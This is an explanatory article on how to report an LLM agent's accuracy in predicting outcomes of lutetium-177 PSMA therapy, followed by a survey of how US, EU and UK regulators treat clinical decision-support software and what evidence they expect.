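In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.7% on real patients and 87.0% on synthetic ones, "outperforming MDAgents and MedAgent-Pro by over 20%". Here is a version that the published data support:

> Among 35 patients who had received several cycles of lutetium-177 PSMA therapy at one hospital, TheraAgent (running on GPT-4o) correctly predicted PSA response in 27 (77%, 95% interval 61% to 88%) and survival past twelve months in 26 (74%, 58% to 86%). GPT-4o with retrieval correctly predicted each outcome in 23 patients. Neither difference was statistically significant.

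The changes are as follows:

- **The patients.** "Several cycles" and "one hospital" tell a doctor which patients the result describes.
- **The counts.** The figure of 75.7% averages two different predictions, and a doctor may care about only one of them. Counts also let a reader recompute everything else.
- **The intervals.** The original claim gives no sense of how uncertain the accuracy is.
- **The baseline.** MDAgents and MedAgent-Pro are natural rivals for a paper about agents, but GPT-4o with retrieval had the best overall accuracy of the seven baselines and is simpler to install.
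- **The gain.** With counts for both methods, the reader doesn't have to work out whether "over 20%" is relative or in points.
- **The significance.** "Outperforming" could suggest an established lead, which these totals can't support against retrieval.
- **The model.** The result applies only to the model tested. The exact version of GPT-4o belongs here too, but the paper doesn't give it.

A report should give the synthetic result its own sentence, such as "Of 400 synthetic patients, based on statistics from trials that TheraAgent also consults, TheraAgent was right about 348 and GPT-4o with retrieval was right about 307." Readers can then see a clear difference between the methods without mistaking it for a result on real people.

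The rewritten sentence lacks some facts that only the team knows. For example, if these were the best results from ten versions of the tool, the team should add that. The sentence is also more than twice as long as the original, which matters in an abstract. Dropping the percentages would shorten it with little loss, but the intervals should stay.

### What the US regulator asks

In the United States, the binding text is a statute. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the law, but this guidance binds neither companies nor the agency. Software falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

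- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or recommends options, so software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation independently, without having to rely mainly on the software.

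None of these conditions requires a minimum accuracy or number of patients. A company can sell a tool that meets all four without the FDA reviewing its evidence, which leaves the hospital to check it.

The fourth condition does concern some evidence. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data and validation results, so that doctors can judge whether the tested patients resemble their own and whether the development and validation data were independent. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites still counts as a device because doctors can't see which inputs it used, how independent the validation data were, or what drove each recommendation. A large dataset therefore doesn't make up for poor disclosure. The guidance sets no minimum sample size and doesn't mention synthetic data.

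A commercial version of TheraAgent would be a borderline case. It reads the written PET/CT report, which the FDA treats as medical information, but a version that read the scan itself would be a device. TheraAgent's single yes-or-no forecast is a problem under the third condition, which the FDA interprets as excluding a specific output or directive. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example the FDA gives is software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant from patient characteristics and published evidence.

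That is close to TheraAgent's survival forecast, except that TheraAgent also uses a memory of past cases. The FDA's decision not to enforce doesn't cover transplant software whose data sources are not "well-understood and accepted" for the purpose. A few dozen stored outcomes from one hospital might well not meet that standard. The decision is also only a policy, which the agency could change without a new law.

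The decision-support guidance doesn't say what evidence a maker needs for software that is a device. The FDA's 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software covered part of that subject, but McCarty (2026) reports in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* that the agency withdrew it in January. The decision-support guidance, reissued later that month, still refers readers to a document with the same name as the withdrawn one on the website of an international regulators' forum.

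On 18 August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on assessing their risk, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The paper creates no requirements, but new guidance on LLMs may follow. One proposal is to rate a device on how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports that approach and suggests using it to decide how much evidence to expect. FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

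### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The main binding text in the EU is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent organization called a notified body must assess the maker before the product goes on sale. The class rises to IIb if a resulting decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The regulation does not exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can check. TheraAgent could plausibly fall in class III, because a false forecast of early death might lead a doctor to withhold a treatment that prolongs life.

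The EU Medical Device Regulation sets no minimum number of patients. Article 61 requires the manufacturer to specify and justify a level of clinical evidence that suits the device and its purpose. The regulation defines clinical data as information about safety or performance that comes from using a device, and results on synthetic patients don't fit that definition well. Nonbinding guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, distinguishes technical performance from clinical performance. Synthetic patients could help show that software processes its inputs correctly, which is part of technical performance, but they are weak evidence of clinical performance.

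The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, though this requirement doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The Act mentions synthetic data as an alternative to sensitive personal data in bias checks, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic patients can stand in for real ones in a clinical test.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The device classes come from older EU law, and much decision-support software falls in class I, the lowest, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. They still need a clinical evaluation, again with no minimum sample size. The MHRA's research data service has released synthetic patient records for developers to use, but this doesn't mean the agency accepts such records as proof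 that a product works on patients.

Both the EU and the UK have proposed changes to how they classify medical software, so a hospital should check which class applies when it buys a tool.
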